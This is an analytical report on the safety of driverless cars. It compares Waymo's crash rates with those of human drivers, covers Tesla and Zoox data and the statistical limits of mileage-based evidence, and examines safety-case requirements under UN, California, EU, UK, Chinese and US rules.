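In San Francisco, the estimated safety advantage of Waymo's cars depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the low figure. The IIHS team also used a larger area, the whole urbanized area including Oakland, and found that human drivers across it had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's figure for human drivers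 is 6.71, about five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47, and most of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to dense city streets, which is reasonable because its cars drive there. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower human rate, so the dispute is about how large the advantage is.

Critics also point out that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone in driverless and human-driven vehicles, and found that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. In that data, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with someone in the car. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in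 the same proportion, there would be about 285 instead of 183, still 72% fewer than for human drivers. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction as injuries. This strong reply suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog SF takes this view, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a fleet safe, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports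 that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Newer cars have better safety equipment, but their drivers can still be drunk or distracted, so the comparison only partly answers the objection.

### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

The IIHS team could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. It counted 10 Zoox crashes and 50 Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says it is impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage in the same way. NHTSA's reporting requirement doesn't apply to driving in China, so these analyses don't cover the fleets that Baidu and other operators run there.

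In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). But *Tesla FSD and Robotaxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least the six in May and June happened before Tesla's statement.

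According to the newsletter, Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, which gives about 12 crashes per million miles. This can't be compared directly with the IIHS figure of 4.06 for human drivers, because companies must report crashes that people usually wouldn't. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as the IIHS team estimated for earlier reports, the rate would be 2.6. The true share is probably higher, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025. Tesla's comparable rate could therefore be above or below the human one.

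The newsletter's claim that the robotaxis are getting worse is also uncertain. If the newsletter's mileage figure and Tesla's cover the same miles, the fleet drove most of its distance after late July, and crashes per mile roughly halved.

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The total number of crashes is a poor measure of the risk to passengers.

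### Has Waymo driven far enough for a claim about deaths?

A fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the American average that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo had driven just under that distance by the end of June 2026. It was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July, and at that pace it would have reached about 360 million by early December.

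That distance is enough only if nobody has died. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data through 2024. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together and reports three in total, so it had between zero and three fatal crashes by June, unless a police report was still missing. The distance a fleet needs rises to 435 million miles with one death and about 711 million with three.

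These distances depend on a national average for all roads. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison because they cover Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. In those areas, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The rate is this high partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet only as safe as these drivers would have a 2% chance of one fatal crash or none over that distance, and a 6% chance of two or fewer. Waymo's mileage would be enough to support a claim that it has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers if it had one or none, but not if it had two or three.

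Even this comparison may make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of its police-reportable crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If its cars do more of their driving on slow streets, human drivers would also have fewer fatal crashes on the same streets, and Waymo would have to drive farther to show a difference. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths.

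### What an average hides

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average over very different types of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

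Nearly half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear. The other analyses suggest that in most of these crashes, another driver hit the Waymo car. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical report from Atlanta, in which a car ran into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light.

An average can also hide a dangerous fault in one kind of situation. Take a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and has the same injury rate as Waymo. Suppose that a software update makes its cars pass one in ten stopped school buses, while human drivers pass one in a hundred. As in the earlier invented example, a car meets a stopped bus every 1,000 miles, and a child is in its path on one illegal pass in 1,000:

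| Per week | Human drivers | Fleet after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Illegal passes | 40 | 400 |
| Children hit | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| All injury crashes | 15.1 | 3.1 |

Around school buses, the fleet is now ten times as dangerous as human drivers, and it hits a child every two and a half weeks. Yet its overall reduction in injury crashes falls only from 82% to 80%, a change that could easily be mistaken for chance.

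Many of Waymo's known failures don't affect its crash figures, because a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything has not had a crash. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues calculated human crash rates for freeways for use in future comparisons.

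### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a software fault affects every car running the same release. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of containing a fault that causes 100 crashes before engineers catch it. The average is one crash per release, but a fleet that drives 200 million miles over 50 releases has about a 60% chance of never having the fault and a 40% chance of having at least 100 crashes from it.

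For a fault like this, 200 million miles provide only 50 independent trials, one for each release. If none of the 50 releases has the fault, the same rule that gives 3/F miles for a crash rate shows only that fewer than about 6% of releases contain it. A long record is therefore much weaker evidence about the next update than one would expect from the mileage.

Shared software also means that one fix can reach every car. Waymo installed its first school bus fix across the fleet in under two weeks. An operator can also take all its cars off a type of road at once, as Waymo did with freeways. The harm from a shared fault depends largely on how quickly the operator notices it, and tracking the average crash rate is a slow way to find one.

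### Gaps in the data

Waymo's published rates combine every software version since the service began, so recent changes have little effect on them. If its injury rate had doubled in the second quarter of 2026, when it drove about 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Waymo says, correctly, that using shorter periods would make the results less certain, but a regulator could still check quarterly figures for warning signs.

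Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, one of its newer cities, but this is weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Average human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and the human mileage data don't allow the comparison to be adjusted for time of day.

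Nearly all the written accounts in the crash reports that Teoh and colleagues read had redactions, and companies had redacted some completely. In a report from October 2026, reproduced by The Machine Record, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it, seriously injuring two people in the speeding car. The date and street names are redacted, so an outsider could not rebuild the scene accurately in a simulator. If police also classed the injuries as serious, this crash would raise Waymo's total from three to four, although its car seems to have done little wrong.

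Companies write these accounts, and their wording can affect the analysis. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but Jang's language model classified only seven of them that way from the text. Companies also fill in the forms differently. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote human was driving, although Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged in all five. In two, the remote driver appeared only in the written account.

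### What fleet records can show about rare situations

A deployed fleet encounters situations as often as they occur on real roads, including ones nobody listed. The upper end of the confidence interval for Waymo's serious-injury crashes is 8.8 in 271.3 million miles, or about one every 31 million miles. All the situations its cars encountered, including any unknown unsafe scenarios, together probably caused serious-injury crashes no more often than that.

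This limits the harm but doesn't identify the situations. Suppose there are ten types of fatal situation, and a car meets each type once in a billion miles. Waymo's fleet would probably have met two or three of them by June 2026, and the rest would still be unknown.

A low crash rate does not show that the training data covered rare situations well. A car can often avoid harm on a city street by stopping, even if its software can't interpret the situation. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles. Remote assistants and limits on where the cars drive can also prevent crashes that the software alone would not have avoided. Stopping is much less reliable on a freeway, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence of how the same software would handle an unfamiliar situation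 at 65 mph.

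## What a safety case contains, and the rules that require one before driverless operation

Regulators often have to decide whether to allow driverless cars on a new type of road before the cars have any record there. The evidence is incomplete because the test fleet has driven too few miles and the simulator may lack important situations. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that the car is safe enough for a stated use. California and the European Union already require one or something very similar, and in June 2026 the United Nations adopted rules that could spread the requirement much further.

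Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the car that could turn out to be false. Evidence is anything relevant to the claim, such as test results, driving logs or an engineering analysis. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Engineers split broad claims into a tree of narrower ones until each is specific enough to test.

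### One branch: stopped school buses

At the top of the tree is the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk. One of the branches might be the claim that it handles stopped school buses throughout its operational design domain. "Handles" is too vague to test, so suppose the developer defines it as illegally passing fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses. The developer could then split the claim into five:

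| Narrower claim | Evidence | A gap that could hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have listed every kind of bus stop the car will meet | Road logs, traffic law, advice from school districts | The list lacks a bus that blocks the driveway the car is leaving |
| The car recognizes the bus, its lights and its stop arm | Simulated and track tests in varied light and weather | All the tests use buses from one manufacturer |
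| The car waits until the arm folds | Simulated, track and road tests | Every simulated wait is short |
| Remote assistants answer the car's questions correctly | Drills and records of past answers | The drills show buses only from behind |
| Software updates don't undo any of this | A repeat of the earlier tests | The tests lack the situation that the update affects |

The argument is that a car will rarely pass a school bus illegally if it behaves correctly at every kind of stop, gets correct help from remote assistants, and continues to do both after each update. The argument fails if any of these claims is false. Waymo attributed the failure behind its 2025 recall to an update, and in the Austin incident of January 2026, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

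Suppose the developer has these results, again with invented figures:

| Evidence | Result | Illegal passes it can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated stops | 20 illegal passes | More than about 1 in 3,200, if the simulator is right |
| 300 stops staged on a track | None | More than 1 in 100 |
| 400 stops met in 400,000 miles of supervised driving | None | More than 1 in 133 |

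Neither the track tests nor the road tests can support a limit of 1 in 1,000, which would take 3,000 stops without an illegal pass, or about 3 million miles of driving. The claim therefore depends on the simulation, and the other tests have to show that the simulation can be trusted. If the engineers rebuild the 300 track tests in the simulator and the car behaves the same way, they have some evidence that the simulator is realistic. The road log helps them check whether the simulator includes the right kinds of stop.

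Because of a coverage gap, a car could exceed the limit on real roads even though its simulated result looked excellent. Suppose that 8 of the 400 stops on the road were each of a kind that the cars met only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 2% of future stops will be of kinds that aren't in the log. If engineers didn't think to simulate those kinds either, no test has included them. A car that illegally passed one in ten of these buses would pass 1 in 500 of all stopped buses, twice the limit, even if it never made a mistake at a familiar kind of stop.

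The developer also has to interpret the supervised miles carefully. If the safety driver braked for a bus before the car did, the log shows a correct stop. The developer then has to work out what the car would have done, usually by replaying the scene in the simulator, so the road evidence also depends partly on simulation.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". In a good safety case, the developer lists the defeaters and either answers each one or acknowledges that it can't. The obvious defeater for the list of bus stops is that nobody can prove the list is complete. The developer can answer it only in part, with an estimate like the 2% above and a plan for noticing new kinds of stop.

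### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions such as a camera that stops working. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. Uber's car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg in time to stop, but its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A driving policy that has never learned what a school bus's stop arm means poses the same kind of danger.

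ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car is dangerous in them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A bus stops ahead at noon, and tests show that the car waits | A closed freeway lane, after Waymo's incidents in May 2026 |
| **Unknown** | An unlisted kind of stop that the car happens to handle | An unlisted kind of stop at which the car would drive on |

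The developer must make the known unsafe scenarios safe, either by changing the car or by excluding those scenarios from its operational design domain. It must also search for unknown unsafe scenarios through road driving, random variation in the simulator and expert analysis. The standard requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not proof that no unsafe scenarios remain, which nobody could provide.

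A scenario counts as unknown if the developer hasn't identified it, even if every school bus driver in the city could describe it. Asking those drivers is an easy way to identify more scenarios, but it won't help find those that are dangerous only because of something inside the software, such as a prediction that the waiting car is in the bus's way.

UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020 and Koopman helped to write, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It includes long lists of hazards and pitfalls for the developer to consider and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a passing score. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in service. For the school bus branch, an indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000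 stopped buses.

ISO 34502 gives a method for deriving test scenarios. Engineers consider separately what could disturb the car's perception, the surrounding traffic and the control of the vehicle, and then combine these disturbances. The car should avoid any reasonably foreseeable crash that a competent and careful driver could prevent. The method produces a more systematic list than brainstorming, but ISO wrote the standard for limited-access highways, where school buses don't normally stop to pick up children.

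### The United Nations rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a parallel UN Regulation, No. 185. Both cover automated driving systems from Level 3 up (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the text took roughly ten years to finalize and emphasizes the safety case over any single measure of performance.

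According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central requirement is that the system be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than the average human driver. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is measured against the average, so it doesn't by itself show that the cars meet the UN standard. The two standards differ greatly for school buses, because thousands of drivers in Austin pass them illegally each year and a competent and careful driver would hardly ever do so.

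Nobody has collected crash statistics for competent and careful drivers, so a manufacturer has to decide how to represent them. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they do this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The proposal describes two approaches. In the first, the car should avoid any crash that a reference driver, a model with a set reaction time and braking force, would avoid. Waymo made a comparison of this kind after its car hit a child in Santa Monica. The second approach is based on behavior and could also cover whether a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand.

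Besides the safety case, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking that the fixes work. Auditors examine these procedures, which have to cover the driving system's whole life. Sandhu and colleagues add that the obligations extend to suppliers and software developers. They also say the rules are based on the assumption that the software won't keep learning by itself in the car and changing how it drives. If it did, it could soon drive differently from the version the manufacturer tested.

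The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real roads. Regulators will probably audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios to ensure that it covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions", according to Inside Global Tech. School buses and road work clearly qualify. A pickup towed backward at an angle is a harder case, and a manufacturer that had overlooked it would have a strong incentive to call it unforeseeable.

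UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that simulators and other test environments must meet "strict credibility criteria". A proposal dated June 10, two weeks before the vote, would add a requirement to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that together produce a simulated test (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). This would be useful because an assessor who saw "no moving stop arms" among the documented limits would know that the simulator couldn't support the school bus claim. DeepScenario's lead author could readily name such limits, but manufacturers can document only the ones they know about.

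Once the cars are in service, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, cybersecurity incidents, emergency maneuvers and unauthorized modifications among the reportable events. Illegally passing a school bus without hurting anyone doesn't clearly fall under any of these. Unless the rules cover it in some other way, a regulator could receive every required report and still not learn of a problem like the one in Austin.

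### Who has to follow the UN rules

The two regulations have nearly the same technical content but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Most of its members approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, and they recognize one another's approvals. The regulation isn't in force yet. UN News reported in June that the new framework would take effect in about a month, but on July 30 the United Nations (2026) notified treaty members that they have six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Even then, it won't bind members that have rejected it or given notice that they won't apply it.

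Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, but it has no direct force in any of them. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start the process of putting all or part of it into national law, and a member that decides it can't tells the UN forum why. An American manufacturer that sells cars only at home therefore has no duty under the UN rules unless federal regulators adopt them.

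Regulators also haven't settled how much evidence is enough. In October 2026, a European Commission paper still listed safety case evidence as needing further work (GlobalAutoRegs). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a guide that should help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements the same way, but the UN forum won't vote on it before March 2027. Until then, two authorities could read the same school bus branch and disagree about whether 400 stops on the road are enough.

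### California's rules

California's rules of April 2026 already apply. They require a safety case before a manufacturer can test a car on public roads, with or without a human at the wheel, and again before it can offer the car to the public. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", in the words of the California DMV, and the manufacturer has to describe its evidence for five kinds of safety:

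| Kind of safety | The question for the school bus branch |
|---|---|
| Functional safety | What does the car do if a camera fails as it approaches the bus? |
| Safety of the intended function | Does it wait for the bus when every part is working? |
| Artificial intelligence safety | Did the policy learn from enough varied examples of stopped buses? |
| Cybersecurity | Could an attacker make the car ignore the bus? |
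| Operational safety | Do remote assistants and maintenance crews do their jobs properly? |

The questions are illustrations, since the rules don't go into this detail. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that "AI safety" concerns risks unique to machine learning and doesn't refer to any specific standard. A manufacturer's discussion of AI safety would be the natural place to say how many school buses its training data contain and in what conditions. The California rules don't require such a count, so a manufacturer could write about AI safety without mentioning what its training data cover.

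The rules are similarly loose about unknown unsafe scenarios. Every safety case must address testing, but the description "may include" how the tests cover "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios", so that part is optional. The section on remote assistance is stricter. The manufacturer must state the average and maximum communication delay between the car and the assistant, describe how it tested the system with those delays, and explain how it trains its assistants. These requirements are sensible, but it's odd that a manufacturer must report a delay of a fraction of a second and can leave out how it tests for unknown dangers.

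The DMV also doesn't ask for all of the evidence because, it says, the material may be "highly technical and voluminous". Manufacturers instead describe how the evidence supports the case. A reviewer might learn that a car passed 100,000 simulated school bus tests without seeing how many kinds of stop those tests included. The department can ask for more information and consult outside experts, but the quality of its review depends heavily on whether it has staff who know what to ask for.

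Before testing on public roads, a manufacturer must test the car in controlled conditions that simulate each operational design domain "as closely as practicable". After that, the DMV receives regular data. It no longer collects reports of every disengagement, when a human or the system switches automated driving off, because it found that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers instead report system failures that prevent the car from driving reliably. This excludes many routine takeovers, but the definition of a system failure uses the word "malfunction". If a test driver takes over because the car is about to pass a school bus, and every part is working as designed, a manufacturer might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Such reports would omit the dangers that ISO 21448 addresses.

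California has another source of information about traffic violations. A police officer can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car in autonomous mode appears to have broken traffic law, even if it hasn't hit anything. These notices cover only violations that an officer learns about.

### Which cars count as autonomous in California

A manufacturer needs a safety case only if its car has an automated driving system, so the requirement depends on how the rules define an autonomous vehicle. They first describe it as a vehicle capable of driving without a human controlling or monitoring it, then add that it is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. Tesla classifies Full Self-Driving as Level 2 driver assistance but has long said it intends the system to drive without supervision. A company in that position could argue that the first sentence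 excludes its car because the current software needs a supervisor, while the DMV could argue that the second includes it because of the company's goal.

The department may use any relevant information to settle such a dispute, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage. A car can be classed as an autonomous test vehicle with or without a human supervisor, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by putting an employee in the driver's seat. However, the rules don't specify how close to its goal a system must be before they apply.

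### What 50,000 miles can show

A manufacturer must also drive a minimum distance on public roads before it can deploy its cars. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the minimum at 50,000 miles in autonomous mode for most vehicles, spread throughout the operational design domain, and 10,000 for low-speed ones. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one, though up to 400,000 miles of either can come from outside California. Most manufacturers must drive 25,000 miles to change the operating parameters of an existing permit.

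These distances are tiny compared with the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a claim about deaths. By the same 3/F rule, 50,000 miles without an event of some kind show, with 95% confidence, only that the event happens less than 6,000 times per 100 million miles:

| Event | Human drivers, per 100 million miles | How many times the human rate 50,000 clean miles would still allow |
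|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 5,500 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 78 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 32 |

A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have about a 39% chance of finishing the test without a crash. If the car met one stopped school bus every 1,000 miles, it would meet about 50 during the test, and handling them all correctly would show only that it illegally passes fewer than about 6% of stopped school buses. In Koopman's example, a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles would have a 5% chance of meeting even one during the test.

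The 50,000-mile minimum would reliably stop a system as bad as Autoware was in the simulated test at Mcity, where it crashed about once every 330 miles. At that rate, it would have about 150 crashes in 50,000 miles. The mileage requirement can screen out obviously unfit cars, but nearly all of the argument about serious injuries and deaths has to be made in the safety case. For trucks, half a million driverless miles without a crash would be a more demanding screen, but a system that passed could still have about three times the crash rate of human drivers in general.

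Raising the minimum wouldn't solve this. Even 5 million miles, 100 times the minimum, would be 1/55 of the distance needed to support a claim about deaths. Specifying what the miles must include would be more useful. For example, a regulator could require 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses, which a developer could seek out by driving near schools when buses are running.

### The European Union: a safety case with fixed tests

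*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a safety argument from the manufacturer and tests that the authorities conduct or witness. It covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a predefined route between hubs, or in automated parking. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle won't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any type of scenario relevant to safety.

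The scenario requirement addresses a weakness of fleet averages. The fleet in the earlier invented example had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but was ten times as dangerous around school buses. It would easily pass the overall comparison, and would fail a scenario comparison only if someone had listed school buses as a scenario.

For the overall comparison, the regulation suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, though a manufacturer can justify another measure. At 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Demonstrating this through test driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need about four and a half years.

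The figure of 1,500 matches the EU's limit on how many driverless vehicles of one type a manufacturer can register per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes this limit and lifts it first for automated valet parking, where the cars can go no faster than 30 km/h. A cap of this kind partly answers Strigini's objection that a mass fleet's record can't justify creating the fleet, because the first cars can build a record while there are too few of them to do harm on a large scale.

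The fixed requirements are precise. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

where v is the closing speed, β the car's maximum braking, ρ the delay before it starts to brake and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. A car that brakes at β needs a distance of v² ÷ (2β) to lose a closing speed of v, and dividing this by v gives the first term. The other two allow for the delay and the gradual start. With the regulation's values of 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds, a car closing at 60 km/h must avoid the collision if it has 1.64 seconds or more. If it has less, the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable.

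The list of scenarios covers several situations in which cars have failed. It includes pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as in Tempe. The road tests include cones, road work and instructions from an enforcement officer, situations where Waymo's cars had trouble in 2026. The list includes buses and school zones but not school-bus stop arms, which European school buses generally lack. The manufacturer must add its own scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable dangers, using both recorded data and expert knowledge, and shouldn't limit them to values already in databases.

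The regulation is also more detailed about simulators than California's. The manufacturer must justify how much difference it tolerates between simulation and reality, list the scenarios it used to validate the simulator, and show that the validation data cover the functions it wants to simulate. If a simulator includes randomness, the manufacturer must measure how much results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly, which would help with the flaky tests researchers found in CARLA. Simulation can't replace the required physical tests. The people who assess the safety case must be competent in ISO 26262 and an early version of ISO 21448.

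### Great Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard close to the UN's. The government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make roads safer. The Act leaves most of the detail about evidence to later regulations. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or, in certain circumstances, to withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

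China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and will apply to new types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). A separate standard, GB/T 47025-2026, covers simulation tests. The "T" marks it as recommended, so manufacturers don't have to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it.

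### The manufacturer's argument against the fixed test

A safety case is the manufacturer's own argument that its car is safe. The company chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and decides which results to describe, and it loses money for every month that approval takes. Cruise didn't mention in its first reports to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Even a company that hides nothing can mislead itself, because engineers trying to show that a car is safe may not look hard for reasons it isn't. This objection applies to the UN rules, which rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting (GlobalAutoRegs).

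The results of fixed tests are harder to dispute, but a car can pass the tests without being safe on the road. A manufacturer that knows the tests can train for them, and the SPHINX experiments suggest that training on named dangers works very well for those dangers. If the tests covered situations that cause 40% of the harm, a car could score perfectly without being tested on the situations that cause the other 60%.

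A fixed criterion can also favor less cautious driving. When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the EU regulation requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car that slowed from 60 km/h to 40 before hitting the pedestrian would meet this requirement, while a more cautious car that slowed from 25 km/h to 6 would not, because it slowed by only 19. The regulation separately requires safe speeds and anticipatory behavior, but assessing those takes judgment, which fixed tests are supposed to avoid.

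The objection to safety cases is therefore a good reason to have outsiders check them, but not to replace them with a list of tests. The EU's approach seems the best of those in force because the authority chooses the combinations of test parameters and can add scenarios from anywhere in the operational design domain. If it keeps them secret until the day of the test, the manufacturer can't train the car for them. A few dozen physical tests can't measure a low failure rate, but they can expose a large gap between the manufacturer's claims and the car's behavior.

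An assessor can also check a list of scenarios without driving. For example, the assessor could ask bus drivers and crossing guards to describe 20 kinds of school bus stop, then look for each one on the manufacturer's list. If the list lacks a tenth of the kinds that such people would think of, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will be missing. This costs almost nothing compared with a test fleet, but it would work only if the manufacturer had to show the assessor its list, which California's rules don't clearly require.

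The manufacturer and the assessor will miss some scenarios, which will first appear on the road. To prepare for them, a company can state in its safety case what observation would prove a claim false, such as more than one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses, and commit to restricting its cars if that happens. Waymo pulled its cars off freeways after repeated incidents in closed lanes. If a safety case already specified when to restrict the cars, a regulator could hold the company to a decision it made before it had a service to protect.

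## What United States federal regulators ask for

No federal agency approved Waymo's cars before they began carrying passengers. The United States has no national equivalent of California's permits or the European Union's type approval. A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA steps in if it finds a violation or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. The agency therefore gets most of its evidence about automated driving once the cars are on the road, often after something has gone wrong.

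### What a manufacturer certifies

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none of them tests how well an automated driving system drives. A robotaxi based on an ordinary car can meet every standard even if it can't recognize a school bus's stop arm.

NHTSA is adapting several standards to cars without manual controls. Its March report to Congress (NHTSA, 2026) lists planned changes to the rules for lighting, windshield wipers, defrosters and gear selection. In June, the agency proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. None of these changes adds a driving test, and they may remove a chance for early scrutiny. A company whose car doesn't meet a standard needs an exemption, as Zoox did for its purpose-built robotaxis, and NHTSA can attach conditions to that exemption. If the standards no longer require a brake pedal,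 companies will have one less reason to apply for an exemption.

The agency is still working out how to judge evidence about driving. Its report describes research on simulation, objective ways to choose test scenarios, and track tests that mix virtual objects with real ones, as Feng and colleagues did in Michigan. The agency was also finishing research it called "introductory" into AI techniques and ways to validate them.

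### Voluntary self-assessments

In 2017, NHTSA published guidance that encourages developers to write a voluntary safety self-assessment, a public document covering 12 topics such as the operational design domain, validation methods and cybersecurity. Developers choose what evidence to include, and they can start testing without NHTSA's approval.

A self-assessment can cover the same topics as a safety case without committing the developer to anything. For example, a developer could write that its cars respond to school buses and that it tests them in simulation, on tracks and on roads. An outsider would learn that the developer has thought about school buses, but would have no figure to check. A safety case would need a testable claim, such as the earlier limit of 1 illegal pass per 1,000 stopped buses.

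### Crash reports

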